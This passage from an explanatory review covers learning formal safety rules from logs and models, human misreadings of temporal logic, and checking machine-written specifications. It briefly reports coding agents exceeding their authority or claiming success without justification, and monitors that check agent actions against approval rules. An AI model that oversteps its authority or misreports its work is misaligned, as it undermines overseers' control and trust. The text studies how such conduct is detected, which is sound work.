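2. Check the original formula on the true distances and label each run safe or unsafe.
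3. Cut the last 100 steps from each run, so that the new formula has to give its verdict early.
4. Search for an STL formula over the observable signals that is true of the safe runs and false of the unsafe ones.

The search begins with a random formula and repeatedly replaces part of it and adjusts its numbers. It keeps changes that reduce the errors and, especially early on, some that don't. Only about 15% of the runs were unsafe, so a formula that classified every run as safe would be right about 85% of the time. To steer the search away from such formulas, the researchers add the error rate on safe runs to the error rate on unsafe runs, and impose a large penalty if either exceeds 70%. They also penalise mistakes more heavily when the robustness is far from zero. The final monitor consists of ten formulas, each learned from a different batch of 200 runs. It adds up their robustness scores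 and raises the alarm unless the total is positive.

In the second case study, the car must change lanes to avoid three traffic cones in front of a broken-down vehicle. The original formula is G(d > 0.75), where d is the distance to the centre of the cones. About 5% of the runs were unsafe. The next table gives the average results on 400 new runs of each task. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of unsafe runs that triggered an alarm.

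| Monitor | Following: accuracy | Following: precision | Following: recall | Cones: accuracy | Cones: precision | Cones: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten mined formulas | 95% | 95% | 77% | 93% | 81% | 96% |
| Vote of ordinary decision trees | 83% | 0% | 0% | 94% | 100% | 4% |
| STL formula from a decision tree | 83% | 0% | 0% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| STL formula from enumeration | 80% | 12% | 3% | 94% | 33% | 4% |

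In the car-following task, 69 of the test runs were unsafe. The mined monitor detected 53 of them on average, with about three false alarms. The older methods missed nearly all the unsafe runs. One returned the formula "true", which never raises an alarm and so was right only in the 83% of runs that were safe. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these methods, which need traces of equal length and so had to work on segments. The ordinary decision trees used only 15 steps at a time, because training on longer segments didn't finish.

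In the cones task, the mined monitor is slightly less accurate than one that never raises an alarm. The averages imply about 27 false alarms in 400 runs, more than the number of unsafe runs. Average precision was still 81%, so a few of the experiment's ten repetitions must have produced monitors with very many false alarms, while the others did well.

One of the mined formulas for car-following is

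F[321,∞] G(black pixels < 37.6)

Nesterini and colleagues interpret the formula as a sign that the car should not get too close to a black object. In a recording that ends, "eventually always" is true exactly when the condition holds at the last step. So, for any recording that runs past step 321, the formula only checks whether the last image has fewer than 38 black pixels. The car ahead and some of the obstacles are black in this simulation, but on a real road a black pixel could come from a shadow or a tyre. The formula they quote for the cones task also reduces to a check of the last image. They had to simplify that one by hand first, because it tested whether the number of orange pixels was below zero. They have not yet tested how well other people understand the formulas.

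The error rates also depend on when the monitor evaluates a run. In the tests, it evaluated each run once, 100 steps before the end. In a moving car, the end of the run isn't known in advance, so the monitor would have to evaluate the run repeatedly, and each evaluation could raise a false alarm. Nesterini and colleagues tried horizons of 50 and 150 steps and found that performance remained high, but they don't report the rate of false alarms in continuous use.

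### Checking one run or proving something about all of them

A monitor checks only the run it observes, even if it uses the original safety formula. It can detect that an agent has broken ¬delete U approve by deleting a file without approval, but it can't rule out violations in other runs. Some formulas also can't be decided while a run continues. A monitor can't refute "F approve" as long as approval might still come, and it can't confirm "G ¬delete" as long as the agent might still delete something.

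A proof about all runs requires a model of the system. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) uses such models to learn rules from policies, the strategies an agent acquires through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The test environment is Frozen Lake, an 8-by-8 grid with two campsites and several holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Once the policy is fixed, the system becomes a Markov chain, a list of states with the probabilities of moving between them.

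The tool PriTL goes through LTL formulas in order of size. For each formula, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that a run satisfies it under each policy, taking every possible run into account. PriTL then compares the lowest probability among the good policies with the highest among the bad ones. If the gap is more than 5 percentage points, it returns the formula with a threshold halfway between the two. If no single formula works, it tries combinations.

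In one experiment, the good policies had learned to reach campsite a and avoid the holes, and the bad ones had learned only to reach the campsite. PriTL returned "with a probability above 76%, the agent never falls into a hole". A policy could satisfy this rule without ever reaching the campsite, because, as in the file example, the bad examples didn't include that kind of failure. When the researchers added bad policies that had learned only to avoid the holes, PriTL returned ¬hole U a with the same threshold. This formula requires the agent to reach the campsite without falling into a hole first.

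In another task, the agent had to visit campsite a and then campsite b. From 10 policies, PriTL learned only that the agent should reach b with probability above 97%. From larger samples of up to 60 policies, it learned that the agent should reach both, but never that a must come first. These rules separated good policies from bad ones, but an engineer who used them as a specification would accept an agent that visited the campsites in the wrong order.

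PriTL's results cover every run of the models, including runs nobody has seen, but they don't cover a lake that is more slippery than the model. PriTL chose the learned rule because it is true of the good policies, so checking it on a new policy is more informative than checking it on those. The models were small, with about 1,000 to 3,000 states in total per experiment, and PriTL took 2 to 24 seconds on the tasks with a correct and an incorrect goal.

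A monitor could not check a rule like "with a probability above 76%, the agent never falls" from a single run. Over many independent runs, it could give only a statistical bound on that probability.

### Learning from the logs of language-model agents

A language-model agent doesn't come with a table of states and probabilities, so researchers must work from its logs. A search of recent preprints found no study that mines temporal formulas from such logs, although one may exist. In the closest work, researchers learn other kinds of rules.

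Cho and colleagues learn state machines from twelve public collections of agent logs, covering tasks such as fixing software, browsing the web and customer service. They first reduce each message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit". Each state stands for the most recent activity, and the machine allows another activity to come next if it did so in the logs. The method usually drops transitions that occurred only once. The machines have between 7 and 43 states, and at least 99.7% of the activity in new logs fits them.

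However, this fit predicted failure no better than chance, because Cho and colleagues built the machines from both successful and failed runs. The assumption that common behaviour is correct does not hold when failure is common, and 84% of the runs failed in the logs of SWE-agent, an agent that fixes software.

Predictions improved when the researchers trained a classifier on labelled runs, using measurements from the machine such as how unusual each step was. On the collection where it did best, the classifier ranked a failed run above a successful one 94% of the time. The researchers also built a simple monitor that flags SWE-agent runs about a third of the way through. Its F1 score was 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 that flagging every run would have scored.

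A machine whose state records only the latest activity also can't express the rule in the file example. If the agent asks for approval, reads a file and then deletes it, the machine is in the "read" state just before the deletion, as it would be if the agent had never asked. An LTL formula such as ¬delete U approve can refer to an approval any number of steps back.

*AgentGuard* (2026) learns conditional rules from failed runs of coding agents that people have already reviewed, such as those in which the agent exceeded its authority or claimed success without justification. The reviews provide the labels that Cho and colleagues' machines lack. However, rules learned only from failures could forbid harmless behaviour that also occurs in successful runs.

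Missing information in the logs may be the biggest obstacle to learning rules about approval. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied temporal rules, such as one requiring approval before any irreversible action, to recorded attacks from public agent-security benchmarks. The recordings largely lacked approvals, timestamps and changes of state, so the rules could do little more than flag risky types of action, and a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. If logs don't record approvals, a miner can't learn from them that approval must come before deletion.

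## Experiments on whether people understand formal specifications

A verifier can't determine whether a mined rule matches what people want, so someone has to read the rule and decide. That person may misread the rule, or read it correctly and overlook something it allows. Researchers often assume that people can judge a formal rule because it is short and precise, but precision guarantees only that the rule has one correct reading.

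Researchers have rarely tested whether people understand formal specifications. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 25 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. Three of these cited research on people to support the claim, and none asked anyone except its own authors to interpret a specification.

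### Reading and writing single formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied mistakes in linear temporal logic (LTL). The idea came from a talk in which a roboticist made an error while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor an audience that knew some LTL noticed. The study had four rounds over two years:

1. In 2020, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them. The software gave more attention to questions that produced disagreement. The wrong answers suggested 15 possible misconceptions.
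2. In 2021, 57 students on the next year's course each answered 19 questions, which the team had chosen from the most revealing ones.
3. Later that year, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL each answered nine of the questions. Most of them worked in formal methods, the field that develops such logics and verifiers.
4. In 2022, 11 students answered 19 questions while thinking aloud, which helped the team tell a slip from a real misconception.

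In each question from the second round on, participants decided whether a trace satisfied a formula, translated a formula into English, or wrote a formula for an English sentence. Most questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

Writing formulas was the hardest task. Students got 47% of their formulas wrong in both the second and fourth rounds, and researchers got 28% wrong. When translating formulas into English, students were wrong 23% to 24% of the time and researchers 15%. The table shows totals for some of the main errors over the last three rounds. One answer can contain several errors.

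| Error | Checking a trace (728 answers) | Formula to English (427 answers) | English to formula (398 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking that "p until q" doesn't require q to happen | 40 | 34 | 2 |
| Thinking that "p until q" requires p to stop when q happens | 11 | 21 | 0 |
| Leaving out or adding an "always" | 4 | 22 | 64 |
| Leaving out or adding an "eventually" | 14 | 5 | 13 |
| Applying a condition at the wrong step | 8 | 24 | 17 |

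One formula caused 16 of the 22 errors with "always" in translations into English:

red → X X X red

X means "at the next step", so the formula means "if the light is red at step 1, it is red at step 4". Participants tended to read it as "whenever the light is red, it is red again three steps later", but the formula would need an "always" at the front to mean that. A trace where the light is red only at step 2 satisfies the formula, which requires nothing if the light isn't red at step 1. Under the misreading, the same trace breaks the rule because the light isn't red at step 5.

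The same misreading could lead someone to approve a dangerous mined rule. In the file example, a reader who mentally adds "always" to the rule "¬delete" would think it bans deletion at every step, although it applies only to the first.

Even researchers wrote formulas that were too loose. One question asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer was

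F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

or "eventually the light is red, and from the next step on it is never red again". If the light is red at steps 1 and 3 and off otherwise, the formula is true because of step 3, although the light was red twice. The writer seems to have assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time the light is red. A correct answer is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which also keeps the light off beforehand.

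Replacing symbols with English words can cause new mistakes. The software used by the second-round students called the X operator "after". Some students wrote it between two conditions, as in ordinary English, and the software accepted this but interpreted it differently. Greenman and colleagues reported the problem to the board of Alloy, the modelling tool on which the software was based, and the board agreed to change the syntax.

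The participants worked without a solver or a practical task, and nearly all the students came from one course, so their error rates may not apply to working engineers. But a verifier might not catch these mistakes, because it checks the formula as written.

### Judging everything a rule allows

To validate a specification, a reader has to translate the formula and decide whether everything it allows is acceptable. Siu and colleagues tested this with 62 adults recruited from a pool of volunteers at MIT and from formal-methods research groups.

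The participants first learned a simple capture-the-flag game and the basics of signal temporal logic (STL), and practised with feedback. In the game, the blue team wins if it reaches a flag and returns it to its home area while avoiding any red players, which never move. Each participant then saw 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. A case consisted of a starting position and a rule that limited how blue could move. Participants chose one of three answers:

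- valid, because every plan that follows the rule wins
- invalid, because no plan can follow the rule
- invalid, because some plan follows the rule but loses

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. They earned $5 for taking part and about 67 cents per correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

The rule appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. In an invented example with the same layout, Blue starts at home, the flag is six squares away, and one red player stands between Blue and the flag. Blue must stay more than one square from red.

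| Format | What the participant sees |
|---|---|
| Formula | G[0,30](distance to red > 1) ∧ F[0,15](distance to flag < 1) ∧ F[0,30](distance to home < 1) |
| Text | All of these are true: at every step from 0 to 30, blue is more than 1 square from red; at some step from 0 to 15, blue is at the flag; at some step from 0 to 30, blue is at home. |
| Tree | Is blue more than 1 square from red at every step from 0 to 30? If yes, is blue at the flag at some step from 0 to 15? If yes, is blue at home at some step from 0 to 30? If yes, the plan follows the rule. A "no" at any point means that it doesn't. |

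A player who fetches the flag and comes back follows the rule. But blue starts at home, so the last condition is already true at step 0, and blue could also follow the rule by walking to the flag, staying there and losing. The correct answer is therefore "invalid, because some plan follows the rule but loses". To fix the rule, its author could replace the last two conditions with F[0,15](distance to flag < 1 ∧ F[0,15](distance to home < 1)), which requires blue to be at home after reaching the flag.

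On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually judged valid rules correctly but were usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the invented case, they would think of fetching the flag and coming back, and answer "valid". Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the data from *Little Tricky Logic*, where people had more trouble recognising that a trace did not satisfy a formula than that it did.

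This bias is a particular problem for mined rules, which tend to allow any kind of failure that is missing from the data.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the text. Siu and colleagues don't give an accuracy figure for each format, so it is hard to tell how large a difference the experiment could have missed. The length and nesting of the rules had no significant effect either, but all the rules were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

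Participants who said they were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 most familiar. These 13 were also very confident and, on average, about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. An expert's confidence that a rule is correct may therefore be weak evidence that it is.

Siu told MIT News that claims of interpretability might be true "in some restricted and abstract sense" but not for practical validation. The experiment supports the first part better than the second. Its participants had only just learned the game, whereas an engineer who has worked on a system for years knows which failures to look for. But judging rules for a real system could also be harder, because winning a game is a much clearer goal than "drive considerately". The researchers chose a clear goal so that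 every question had an objectively correct answer. A computer could in principle check such a goal, so the experiment is only a proxy for cases where people are needed.

### Practice with examples

The same laboratory then tried a teaching method in which people learn by doing a task instead of only reading about it. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 adults to judge ten rules each. In their game, a single robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. The rules were longer than in the earlier experiment, with 43 to 97 symbols, but participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

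A control group answered directly, while two other groups first had to draw paths for the robot. They needed three winning paths that followed the rule to answer "valid", or one losing path that followed the rule to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the rule.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
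| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The overall accuracy of 65% is not clearly an improvement on the earlier 45%, because participants chose between two answers here and among three in the earlier experiment, where guessing was less likely to be right. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up on the task.

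The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit from drawing paths with feedback. The analysis included about 14 people per group, and a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 6 points worse to 16 points better. But drawing paths took about twice as long, and even 78% accuracy would leave more than a fifth of the judgements wrong.

The exercise may also have reinforced the habit of looking for winning plans. One losing path that follows the rule proves that the rule is invalid, but three winning paths don't prove that it is valid, because an invalid rule usually allows some wins. In the group without feedback, a third of the paths broke the rule. When the rule was invalid, the paths accompanying wrong answers followed it more often than the paths accompanying right answers. Some participants therefore probably gave the right answer for the wrong reason, by drawing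 a losing path that the rule didn't allow.

One participant used a better strategy: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged". If the robot couldn't get caught, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such failures, and testing lawyers and compliance officers, whose work already involves finding loopholes. They also suggest showing the reader generated paths that only just satisfy the rule. In the invented flag case, a path that ends at the flag would make the fault obvious.

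### Why better understanding can lower trust

A user who understands a bad model better should trust it less, even though people often hope that explanations will increase trust. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) found that better understanding of such models went with lower trust. They surveyed 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

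Participants saw seven scenarios in which a model recommended approving or refusing a loan. The main model was biased, and in one test it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. The explanations came from existing tools, most of which show how much each input, such as education or sex, pushed the model towards its decision. The researchers measured understanding by asking what the model would decide, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed towards the decision. They measured trust by asking participants how accurate they thought the model was and how willing they were to rely on it.

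Across six kinds of explanation of the biased model, participants who understood it better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. They were also more likely to notice that the model was unfair, and those who noticed this trusted it less, which seems to explain the correlation. When the analysis controlled for perceived bias, understanding had no significant effect on trust.

The researchers then ran three controlled comparisons. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations.

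| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the effect of each input explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Use a fairer model | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Redesign the display so that bias is less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

People rightly trusted the fairer model more. Redesigning the display also raised trust, but left the model as biased as before. Anyone who measured only trust would count both changes as improvements.

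The effects on trust are modest and were measured through ratings, not real decisions. Kaufman and colleagues also note that seeing sex listed as an input may have made participants suspicious from the start. Participants trusted the model more when they thought it would give them a loan, a reason unrelated to how well they understood it.

Trust is justified when people rely on good models and reject bad ones. In the following invented example, a hospital has to choose which models to use, and half of the candidates are safe.

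| | Accepts safe models | Accepts unsafe models | All acceptances | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Explanation A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Explanation B | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

An explanation can raise trust in models without improving judgement, or improve judgement without leading a hospital to accept more models. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it includes both safe and unsafe models.

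Rules checked by a verifier could affect people like either explanation. A refuted rule may reveal that a model is unsafe, as B does. But a proof might also reassure people about a rule too weak to protect anyone, such as the one the verifier proved for the relief valve.

### What this means for simple box rules

None of these experiments tested rules such as "if blood oxygen is at most 75%, call a doctor". The closest was Anchors, a tool in the loan surveys that gives an if-then rule on the inputs and how often the model's prediction stays the same when the rule applies. Participants who saw Anchors had the lowest average score for understanding, 23.0, compared with 41.2 for the best tool.

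This doesn't show that if-then rules are hard to understand, because the questions were about which input had the largest effect and which inputs pushed towards a decision. Most of the other tools show these things directly, but an if-then rule doesn't. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of information in an explanation may affect the scores. A fairer way to test a rule would be to show people a new case and ask them what the rule implies for it.

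Box rules should be easier to read than temporal formulas, because they contain no "until" or implied "always" and readers don't have to keep track of steps. To see whether a patient meets the condition, a nurse only has to compare a few measurements with their limits. So most people could probably apply one box rule correctly to one patient.

Judging whether the rule is right is a different task, and the results for temporal logic suggest that people may find it hard. The reader has to check whether the required output is wrong for any patient the rule covers, and someone who thinks of a typical patient could easily miss an exception. The reader also has to notice what the rule leaves out, such as patients who narrowly miss its conditions. Lists of exceptions and overlapping rules, like the 30 that SpecTRA produced for video streaming, make the task harder.

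Knowledge of the subject could make up for much of this. A clinician would probably notice the misprinted heart-rate rule in Gisolfi's thesis, for example. But someone would have to test this by giving clinicians a mixture of right and wrong rules.

### A test of whether verified rules help

The experiments above didn't compare people who used verified rules to judge a model with people who judged it without them. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but without one there is no direct evidence that verified rules help people decide whether to trust a model.

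A suitable experiment could use Gisolfi's task of classifying hospital alerts. The researchers would prepare, for example, 20 forests with similar average accuracy. Ten would be safe, and ten would have a serious fault that the researchers had confirmed independently, such as missing one kind of emergency. Doctors and nurses would then decide whether each forest was fit for use and rate their confidence. Each participant would belong to one of four groups:

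| Group | Information about each forest |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Accuracy and false alarm rate |
| Verdicts only | The same, plus how many safety rules the verifier proved, without the rules themselves |
| Rules only | Accuracy, false alarm rate and the rules, but no verdicts |
| Rules and verdicts | Everything above, plus the scope of each proof and any counterexamples |

Comparing the "rules only" and "rules and verdicts" groups would show whether verification helps people who can already read the rules. If people in the "verdicts only" group accepted more forests, both safe and unsafe, than those in the "accuracy only" group, the mere mention of proof would be raising trust without improving judgement.

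Some of the rules should be wrong, for example with a limit reversed, so researchers can see whether people still question a rule after a verifier has proved it. The participants should include people who would make such decisions in their work, because the general public might miss errors that are obvious to a nurse.

The experiment would need to be larger than the one by Hurley and colleagues. If scores varied as much as in theirs, an experiment comparing two groups would need about 35 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 10 percentage points, and about 140 per group to detect an improvement of 5 points.

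The faults should also vary in whether the rules cover them. If a forest misses patients with very low blood oxygen and there is a rule about blood oxygen, the verifier can expose the fault. But if the fault concerns a condition that no rule mentions, the forest could satisfy every rule and still be unsafe. If people who see the rules and verdicts accept such forests more often than people who see only the accuracy, then verification has made their decisions about those forests worse.

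## Checking that a machine-written specification says what was meant

People often misjudge formal rules, but having a language model judge them instead is also risky. Language models already write specifications, the programs that must meet them, and the proofs that they do. Such a proof can be correct but prove a narrower statement than the one somebody asked for.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly for programs and mathematical theorems, where somebody has written down in ordinary language what they want.

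### A correct proof of too little

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and a model writes the specification "no number in the output is smaller than the one before it". As *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification. Extra conditions rule out some wrong outputs but can still allow others. The table shows what different specifications allow when the input is 3, 1, 3.

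| Specification of the output | A wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| In order | an empty list |
| In order, with the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, with the same length and the same set of values | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, with each value as often as in the input | none |

A narrow precondition can cause the same problem. If the specification applies only to lists that are already in order, a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies it.

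Requiring too much is an easier mistake to notice than requiring too little, which lets the proof succeed and gives nobody a reason to look for a problem. If the specification requires each number to be larger than the one before it, no correct program can satisfy it for this input, because 3 appears twice. The proof then fails, and someone looks for the reason.

### Translating the specification back into English

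The tool claimcheck uses two language models to check whether a specification matches a request. The first translates the specification into English without access to the request. The second, the judge, compares this translation with the request without access to the specification. This division addresses a concern raised by Amster and colleagues, who argue that the request can bias a model given both texts. For example, a model given a request for sorting may interpret a specification as requiring sorting when it requires less.

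One example request is to remove the front element of an array. The specification is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and its postcondition contains a[0..a.Length − 1], which means everything except the last element. The first model translated the expression with that meaning, and the judge detected that the program would remove the last element instead of the first.

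Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements. Of these, 362 are Dafny specifications and the rest are mathematical theorems in the formal languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. In 1,380 pairs, somebody had altered the request or the formal statement to make them disagree. All 182 faulty Dafny specifications still pass the verifier. To stop a judge from scoring well just by noticing alterations, the team also rewrote 1,029 of the correct statements without changing their meaning, for example by joining two conditions with "and".

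The next table compares claimcheck with a single model that is given both sides and the same hints about harmless rewrites and common mismatches. Two of the Lean figures are calculated from the reported averages.

| Check | Faulty statements accepted | Correct statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny, single model | 7.7% | 14.4% |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| Lean, single model | 4.1% | 29.5% |
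| Lean, claimcheck | 11.6% | 12.6% |

Claimcheck did better than the single model in all four languages by the team's main measure, which weights both kinds of error equally. Its average error rate was 7% to 12%. But on Lean it accepted almost three times as many faulty statements as the single model. For Lean, the single model might therefore be the better choice for someone who wants to keep narrow specifications out of a safety-critical system, despite its many false alarms.

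Hiding the request from the translator seems to help, since claimcheck caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the faulty statements when the translator could see it. However, the choice of judge may matter more than splitting the work between translator and judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash, working alone with the hints, had an average error rate of 4% to 8%, and a version of claimcheck that used it as the judge was within a percentage point of this in every language.

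Faults in real specifications may also be harder to catch than those in the test. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the faulty statements are just the opposite of the correct one. All the statements are short, and Amster and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover specifications too long to read in one pass.

### When the models share a mistake

Claimcheck's judge isn't given the specification, so it can't correct a bad translation. This is most dangerous when the translator misreads the formal language in the same way as the model that wrote the specification.

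Suppose the request is "whenever the light is red, it is red again three steps later". The writing model leaves out the "always" operator, as people often do, so its formula covers only the first step. If the translator makes the same error in reverse, its English version will still say "whenever". The judge then compares two matching sentences and accepts the faulty formula. Hiding the request from the translator doesn't prevent this, because the error comes from what the models have learned.

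Suppose the writing model makes this mistake in 10 of 100 specifications. If the translator misreads one in ten of the faulty formulas, one mistake goes undetected, but if a shared misunderstanding causes it to misread half of them, five do.

The claimcheck benchmark can't measure this risk, since its faults came from deliberate alterations and not from a model's misunderstanding. Amster and colleagues tried using Gemini as both translator and judge, which changed average accuracy by at most 1.1 points. But in that test the judge could also see the specification, which Gemini hadn't written.

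An earlier project, Mathesis, tested statements that models had written and people had labelled. Amster and colleagues report that translating these statements back into English did worse than direct comparison, with an F1 score of 0.65 against 0.85. Shared mistakes could explain this, but so could poor translation by DeepSeek-V3, the older model that did all the checking.

Using models from different developers might reduce shared mistakes, but they probably learn from much of the same text. A better safeguard is to have an ordinary program evaluate the formula on examples. For the faulty formula about the light, the program would report that a trace with red only at step 2 is acceptable. A person who compares this result with the request can see that something is wrong without reading the formula.

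### Attacking a specification with wrong programs

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) test specifications in *SWE-PROOF* by trying to write wrong programs that satisfy them. They started from 500 real bug reports and feature requests for Python software, each with a known fix, and built a reference specification for each. Language models write the wrong programs, but the verifier checks whether each attempt succeeds.

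One task concerns Django, a framework for building websites, which should clear an object's identifier after deleting the object from the database. An attacker wrote 20 programs meant to satisfy the specification without doing the job properly. One cleared the identifier only if it wasn't zero, and another deleted twice. The verifier accepted only one of the 20, which cleared the identifier first and restored it if the deletion failed. This program also passed the project's own tests, so it was a different but correct solution. An earlier version of the specification had allowed two wrong programs, and the team had rewritten it to exclude them.

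The team also audited specifications written by the model Claude Opus 4.8. Three auditors, again language models, voted on whether each specification:

- admits every input that the corrected code should handle
- accepts the intended behaviour
- rejects faulty versions of the functions it describes
- makes only true assumptions about the existing code
- covers all the behaviour that the report requires

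A specification passed only if a majority of the auditors accepted it on all five points. In one setting, Opus had to write only a specification and a small program that satisfied it. In the other, it wrote the specification while also fixing the software. The table shows the share of specifications that the auditors rejected for each of three verifiers.

| Verifier | Specification only | With a fix that worked | With a fix that failed |
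|---|---|---|---|
| Nagini | 54% | 58% | 95% |
| Velvet | 40% | 45% | 93% |
| Lean | 39% | 49% | 89% |

With Nagini, the auditors rejected 64% of the specifications that came with a fix, whether or not the fix worked. A stronger model did that audit, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that Opus wrote worse specifications when it also had to fix the software.

The specifications that failed usually left something out. In the specification-only setting, 37% to 52% didn't cover all the required behaviour, while no other fault affected more than 16%. Opus mostly described the right behaviour for the functions it included, but it included too little, as in the specification that required only an ordered list.

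In another Django task, a web form had to handle dates with an impossibly large year. The real fix returns the text "0-0-0" for such dates and a different text for other invalid dates. Opus wrote a specification that recorded whether a date was valid but not which text to return. The verifier accepted Opus's program, but the fix returned the wrong text and failed the tests. In that run of 500 tasks, 69 fixes failed even though they came with a verified program.

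The audits seem to identify real problems in the specifications. With Nagini, 22% of the fixes failed when the auditors had rejected the specification, compared with 2% when they had accepted it. The auditors didn't know which fixes had worked. Opus resolved about 95% of the tasks when given the correct reference specification, compared with 85% with no specification. Writing its own specification gave no clear improvement.

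However, the auditors in the specification-only setting could see the real fix, which doesn't always match the report. In one case, a report about the scikit-learn library proposed limiting a threshold to 1, but the maintainers set it to infinity. A specification that followed the report would have contradicted the fix. Some of the rejected specifications may therefore match what the person who filed the report meant, though not what the maintainers later decided. Ma and colleagues call the verdicts "evidence rather than proof".

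### Simpler statements that follow from the proved one

An English translation of a specification is easy to read but can be wrong. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a restatement that a computer can check. Hickey directed a group of AI agents that took five weeks to build a system ranging from application software to a chip design, with machine-checked proofs for parts of it. His method calls for each proof to come with a "certificate" (different from a verifier's proof certificate) that restates the specification in simpler vocabulary. Lean, a formal language and proof checker, then confirms that the original specification implies the restatement.

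A certificate can therefore state less than the agents proved, but never more. For the sorting program, the full specification implies "the output is as long as the input" and "the input 3, 1, 3 gives 1, 3, 3". A specification that requires only an ordered output implies neither, so an attempt to certify either statement from it would fail and show that the specification is incomplete.

But somebody has to think to ask for those statements. "The output is in order" also follows from the faulty specification, and a reader who took it for a full description of sorting would accept the program that returns an empty list. The certificates are also in formal language, so people can misread them. Hickey acknowledges that no checker can tell whether the specification is what people want, or whether a reader has understood what was proved.

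The system includes 1,884 lines of certificates, and Hickey says he questions the agents about their proved statements every day. He is a specialist in formal methods, though, and reports no test of whether other people understand the certificates or find more faults by using them. The argument for certificates is logically sound, but it has no experimental support yet.

### Applying these methods to trained models

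Certificates should work well for box rules. Under the earlier pump rule, the forest predicts failure from 2 to 6 bar and from 20 to 30 °C, except above 4.5 and up to 4.9 bar. This implies a simpler rule, that the forest predicts failure from 2 to 4.5 bar and from 20 to 30 °C. Shrinking the box keeps the rule true, unlike Gisolfi's suggestion of leaving out the exception. A short program can check that the smaller box lies inside the original one and avoids the exception.

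Box rules also don't need a language model to translate them, because a template can turn each limit into a phrase, which removes the risk of a shared misreading at that step. Temporal formulas would benefit more from claimcheck's kind of translation, though its error rates were measured on other kinds of statement and may not apply to them. Translation doesn't help with rules about neurons, because "neuron 31 is off" is no more useful in English than in logic.

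The larger difficulty is finding something to compare the translation with. If people wrote the rules, as they did for the hospital alerts, there is usually text explaining what they wanted. Comparing Gisolfi's table of rules with his discussion of them would probably have caught the misprinted heart-rate limit. A mined rule often has no such text. A language model could write a request based on the rule, but that request would match the rule even if the rule was wrong.

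Engineers could instead write down what they expect of the model before they see any mined rules. Hickey similarly has people write and review the objectives in prose before the agents start work. A hospital could also compare mined rules with its existing policy on when to call a doctor, and first examine any rules that contradict it. But one reason to mine rules is to find some that nobody had thought of, and the earlier text may not cover those.

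The attacks in SWE-PROOF could also be adapted to look for a bad model that satisfies all the mined rules. One example is the video player that always chooses 750 kbps, which satisfies every rule SpecTRA found. Ma and colleagues could run a suspicious program through the project's tests to find out whether it was wrong. Checking a trained model in the same way would require labelled outcomes or a simulator. The auditors' most revealing question was whether the specification covers everything required, which has no clear answer when nobody has stated the requirements.

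Rules that come from the model itself carry a further risk. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk for ordinary programs. The researchers gave three language models 903 faulty C programs with the original requirements, without mentioning the faults, and asked for specifications. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. In 185 cases the verifier accepted a faulty program because the specification had copied the program's mistake (111 cases) or was too weak (74 cases). The researchers sorted the specifications automatically, and their method agreed only moderately with human judgement, so the exact counts are uncertain.

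These language models were given the correct requirement and still sometimes wrote specifications that matched the faulty program. Methods that mine rules from a network's neurons, or add exceptions until a proof succeeds, have no stated requirement to work from. If such a rule captures an error in the model, a fluent English translation could make the error look intentional.

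## What a verified specification tells a user or an auditor

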